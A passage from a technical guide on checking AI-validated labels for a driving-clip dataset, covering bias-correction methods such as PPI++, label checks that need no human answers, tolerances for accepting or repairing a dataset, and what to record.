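Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's preferences between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They had between 414 and 494 comparisons for each pair of models, and treated a random tenth as the human-checked sample. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. The 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful. The PPI intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The uncorrected figures were badly wrong in several cases, and for some pairs their intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data.

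PPI++ was clearly the best correction, but it isn't clear that the AI judges helped. By the usual formula, 40 to 50 human verdicts alone would give a 90% interval about 25 points wide. The judges were weak on this task. Their acceptance rates for the two kinds of item differed by only 14 to 46 points, compared with 76 for the example validator.

Lee and colleagues studied when AI verdicts with the Rogan-Gladen correction beat the same number of human verdicts alone. For the corrected verdicts to do better, an AI judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items has to be right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited AI verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on a similar set of preferences met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

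Arawjo offers a way to predict the gain. If ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and people's, a random sample of m human verdicts out of N items is worth about

m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

human verdicts. For the example validator, ρ² is about 0.58, so 200 human checks are worth about 460. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, where the gain is about 1.5 times, and dropping it below 0.2. He recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, with 15 as an absolute minimum. These are minimums for the method to work, and they don't guarantee a useful answer. With 30 labels, the margin in the clip example would still be about 12 points.

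The figures need correcting even when an AI judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a scale, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was very high, because a judge can rank items almost as people do and still favour one group slightly. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement lowered the rate of false findings, but at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 it was still about 37%, when it should have been 5%. In one simulated example, a judge that preferred long answers found no difference between two versions of a feedback tool. After correction with 15 human ratings for each version, the one with shorter answers scored higher by 1.43 points out of 25.

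The same thing can happen if a validator is more lenient with one kind of clip, so applying the correction within each group is worthwhile, as Edwards and colleagues also advise when error rates differ. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence for many groups at once, including some that nobody has specified. The adjustment reduced bias and improved accuracy on human preference datasets, but these are quite different from driving clips.

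The team also has to keep the clips for the correction separate from those it used to tune the validator's instructions. If the validator's answers match people's on 30 out of 30 clips, PPI treats it as perfect, although by the rule of three it could still be wrong on up to about 10% of clips.

### Checking labels without human answers

All of these methods need people who can give the right answer. Hansen (2026), in the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes a check that works without them. A model labels a text, for instance as positive or negative news for a company. It then writes many new texts from that label and a rough description of the original. The label passes if the new texts are about as similar to the original as they are to each other.

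Two further tests guard against circular reasoning. First, when the model labels a new text it has written from a given label, it must choose the same label again, which Hansen's experiments required at least 90% of the time. Second, texts written from different labels must differ clearly from each other. The label "mostly negative" failed the first test on two passages, where the model chose it again only 5% and 7% of the time, which suggests that the scale was too fine.

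Hansen tried the method with Claude 4.5 Sonnet on two sets of 100 sentences from financial news. On sentences where all the human labellers had agreed, 82% of the model's labels passed and 92% matched the human label. On sentences with low agreement, 68% passed and 65% matched. Although the totals are similar, some of the labels that passed differed from the human label. Hansen argues that these labels reflected effects on share prices that the people missed. That may be true of some, but there is no independent answer to check them against.

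The method can't detect errors in labelling and writing that cancel each other out, which is a serious weakness for traffic rules. A model that mistakes Japan's triangular stop sign for a "give way" sign will label it that way, and will describe the same triangle when asked for a Japanese "give way" sign, so its label would probably pass. Hansen acknowledges this limitation but considers such errors very unlikely. The method could help a team find badly worded questions before it pays for human review, but it can't replace the review.

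### Accepting, repairing or discarding a dataset

Before it sees the results, the team should decide how many bad clips it can tolerate, which depends on what the test is for. If a share e of the clips have wrong labels, they can shift a system's score by up to e and the difference between two systems by up to 2e, because a wrong label can count against the system that was right and in favour of the one that was wrong. With 13.5% bad clips, a system that is right on 95% of the good ones could score anywhere from 82% to 96%. To distinguish a 95% accurate system from a 96% accurate one, the team needs fewer than 0.5% bad clips, unless it has good reason to think that the bad clips affect both systems equally. A tolerance of 1% is enough if the systems differ by more than two percentage points.

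| Result of the review | Decision |
|---|---|
| The upper limit is below the tolerance, overall and for each important condition | Accept |
| The interval includes the tolerance | Check more clips, with a sample size fixed in advance |
| The lower limit is above the tolerance, and most errors have a few causes | Repair, then draw a new sample |
| The lower limit is above the tolerance, and the errors have no clear pattern | Have people check every clip, or discard the set |

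In the example, the lower limit is 9.9%, so the dataset fails any reasonable tolerance. At three minutes a clip, checking all 5,200 accepted clips would take 260 hours. If most of the 40 errors in the sample involve, say, temporary lane markings, it is much faster to find every clip with such markings and check only those. Suppose this removes 650 of the 700 bad clips and no good ones. Then 50 of the remaining 4,550 clips (1.1%) are bad, so the set is much better but would probably still fail a test for 1%. The team can't estimate the new error rate from the original sample, because it used those clips to find the fault.

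Discarding is sensible if few clips fit. If 58% of the accepted clips are bad, reviewers must check 2,160 clips to find 900 good ones, and recording new ones in the right place may be cheaper.

### What to record and when to check again

Someone who didn't take part should be able to repeat the calculation from the record. Arawjo's checklist for published studies includes the exact model version and instructions, how the researchers drew the sample, who the human raters were and how well they agreed. The record for a dataset also needs to include its conditions of use and the reason for the decision. The entries for the example could look like this.

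| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions of use | The written questions and limits, the place, and the traffic rules with their dates |
| Data | 10,000 clips, with their sources, recording dates and numbers in each group |
| Validator | Model version, provider, full instructions, settings and date of the run |
| Verdicts | 5,200 accepted and 4,800 rejected, with the answer to each question |
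| Samples | A random 300 accepted and 100 rejected clips, with the list of clips and how the team drew them |
| Reviewers | Their qualifications, what they could see, how often they agreed and how many planted errors they caught |
| Errors | 40 of 300 accepted clips unfit (9.9% to 17.6%), and 10 of 100 rejected clips fit (5.5% to 17.4%) |
| Correction | The method, and the source of any error rates from earlier work |
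| Decision | "Repair", with the tolerance of 1%, the date and the name of the person responsible |

Reviewers need to keep the counts as well as the percentages, because finding no errors in 3,000 clips is much stronger evidence of a low error rate than finding none in 30.

Some later changes require a new check, but the team can often reuse part of the old one.

| Change | What the team can reuse | What it has to do again |
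|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | People's answers, if nobody used them to write the instructions | Run the validator on the reviewed clips and measure its error rates |
| New traffic rule or wider operational design domain | Answers that the change doesn't affect | Have people recheck the affected clips, and update the validator's rules |
| New country, camera or data supplier | The procedure and the questions that still apply | Draw a new human-checked sample |

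Hansen treats a model and its instructions as a single unit because changing either can alter the labels. A result for one combination therefore doesn't carry over to another.

One easy way to check for an unannounced change is to track the share of clips the validator accepts. Between two batches of 10,000 independent clips from the same source, chance alone should rarely move this share by more than about 1.5 percentage points. If it falls from 52% to 45%, either the clips or the validator have changed, and running the old reviewed clips through the validator again will usually show which. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because new false validations and new false rejections can cancel out.
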